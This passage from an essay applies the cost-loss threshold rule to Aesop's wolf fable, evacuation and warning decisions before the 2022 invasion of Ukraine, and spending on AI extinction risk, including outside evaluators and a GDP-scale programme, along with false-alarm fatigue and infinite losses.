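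These are good reasons to distrust precise probabilities. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject each precaution, and rejecting one means treating the probability as too low to justify it. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine beliefs, includes the option of keeping a set of probabilities instead of merging them into one. This fits the sceptics' objection better than giving no estimate, because a range is enough to make a decision when both ends of it favour the same choice.

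### When a precaution is worth its price

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to the early twentieth century. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, and the chance of the loss is p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not can expect to lose p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, that is, when

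p > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss threshold, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 give up $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above $60 ÷ $600, or 10%. If a precaution removes only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C ÷ (e × L).

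On 12 December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion at 35%. That covered any part of Ukraine in any month of 2022, so suppose only half of it, 17.5%, applied to Kyiv that winter. Suppose also, with invented figures, that three months in Lviv would cost a Kyiv family $3,000 in rent and lost pay, and that they would regard being caught in a siege as equivalent to losing $50,000. Leaving would then be worthwhile if the chance of being caught in a siege was above 6%, and 17.5% is almost three times that. Even a sceptic who put the chance of invasion at 15%, and halved it in the same way, would have had reason to go. The family might still have waited a few weeks, since American officials were talking about early 2022, but finding a room in Lviv in December would have cost them very little.

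The Ukrainian government faced a harder decision at the same 35% probability. In Khurshudyan, *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, Zelensky said that telling people to prepare would have cost $7 billion a month from October. A warning on 12 December would therefore have cost about $17 billion by the time of the invasion, and would have been worth it if it reduced the damage of an invasion by more than $49 billion. The monthly figure is probably too high, because it matches what Ukraine lost each month once the war had begun. At $2 billion a month, the required reduction in damage falls to $14 billion.

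Zelensky defended his public calm by saying that a warning would have made the damage worse. If he was right, no probability of invasion could have justified a warning. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that many Ukrainians reacted angrily to the interview and described what they would have done differently had they known. They disagreed with him about what a warning would have done, so a better forecast would not have settled the dispute. Quieter measures, such as sending more troops to Hostomel airport, would have cost much less and been justified at a much lower probability of invasion.

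### One AI precaution at 20% and at 0.12%

Setting a threshold for AI requires putting a dollar value on extinction. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies apply to safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, not counting foreigners or future generations.

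Suppose a programme paid for outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, cost $10 billion over ten years and removed 1% of the risk, so that a 20% chance became 19.8%. Its threshold would be $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $3,400 trillion), or 0.03%. The table compares it with spending 1% of American GDP, about $310 billion, every year for ten years. Charles Jones assumes spending a full year's GDP would remove about a quarter of the risk, which implies this larger programme would remove about 3.4%.

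| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Sceptic at 0.12% | Concerned expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% | Act | Act |
| 1% of GDP for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 3.4% | 2.7% | Do not act | Act |

The sceptic and the concerned expert agree about the evaluators, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 160. They would disagree if the sceptic thought evaluators would remove less than about 0.25% of the risk. How much of the risk evaluators would remove is therefore a more useful question for them to argue about than the size of the risk, and the work of evaluators such as METR offers some evidence on it.

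Insiders and sceptics can also agree on priorities. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of total risk and still rank the available precautions in the same order. A regulator with a fixed budget needs the ranking more than the total.

The evaluators' $10 billion programme would be harder to justify if it prevented only the smaller disaster in the worked example. Even at the insiders' probability of 4.9%, a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of only $4.9 billion. The case for the programme therefore rests on the larger harm, and nobody can test the estimates of that harm.

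Charles Jones's conclusions are bolder than the table. For a 1% risk, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. His inputs do not seem to support this. With average GDP of about $86,000 a person, the spending would total about $136,000 each over the ten years, while removing a third of a percentage point of risk to a life worth $10 million is worth about $33,000. He told Gilson (2026) that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk before acting and that 1% is enough. That is true for cheap precautions, but whether a 1% risk justifies expensive ones depends on their price. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it.

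### Frequent false alarms

The threshold already allows for false alarms. A villager who responds at a 10% chance of a wolf will run up the hill about ten times for each wolf, at a total cost of $600, to save $600 worth of sheep. But the rule works only if people keep responding, and Aesop's villagers stopped after two or three false alarms.

Roulston and Smith add this to the model. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold at which forecasters issue it, so 10% of people obey a service that warns at 10%, and everyone obeys one that warns only when certain. If every forecast probability is equally common, the best warning threshold is about 58% (1 ÷ √3) for any small C ÷ L. The British weather service used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone obeyed.

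Raising the threshold works badly for rare events, because forecasts above 58% hardly ever occur and a cautious warner would almost always stay silent. When Roulston and Smith modelled rare events and users who were very intolerant of false alarms, choosing the best threshold saved less than 5%. AI catastrophe also presents this problem. Even most worried experts put its probability well below 58%, so a public official who waited for that level of confidence would probably never warn anyone.

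Roulston and Smith prefer to publish the probability and let each user compare it with their own costs. The family with $3,000 at stake and the government with $17 billion could then see the same 35% and act differently, without anyone having issued a false alarm. Precautions that work without public attention also help. Controls on what an AI agent can access keep working after people have tired of warnings, as long as the company keeps paying for them.

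### Losses without a limit

If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any probability above zero justifies any precaution, however drastic. The rule is then no longer useful, because almost every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction. Slowing AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let a less careful government build the technology first. With an infinite loss on both sides, the rule gives no way to choose between them, and a 0.12% risk justifies the same precautions as a 20% one.

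Counting everyone who might ever live leads towards the same difficulty, even though the number is finite. Shulman and Thornley argue that this reasoning goes too far, because governments following it would have to reduce extinction risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the present population already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

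Counting only the loss to living people makes the answer depend on the probability again, but leaving out future people is a moral choice that affects the answer as much as the forecasts do. If a reader valued future people at 100 times the present population, the threshold for spending 1% of GDP would fall from 2.7% to 0.027%, and the sceptic, who puts the probability at 0.12%, would also support the spending. If the reader valued them at ten times the present population, the threshold would be 0.27% and the sceptic would still oppose it.
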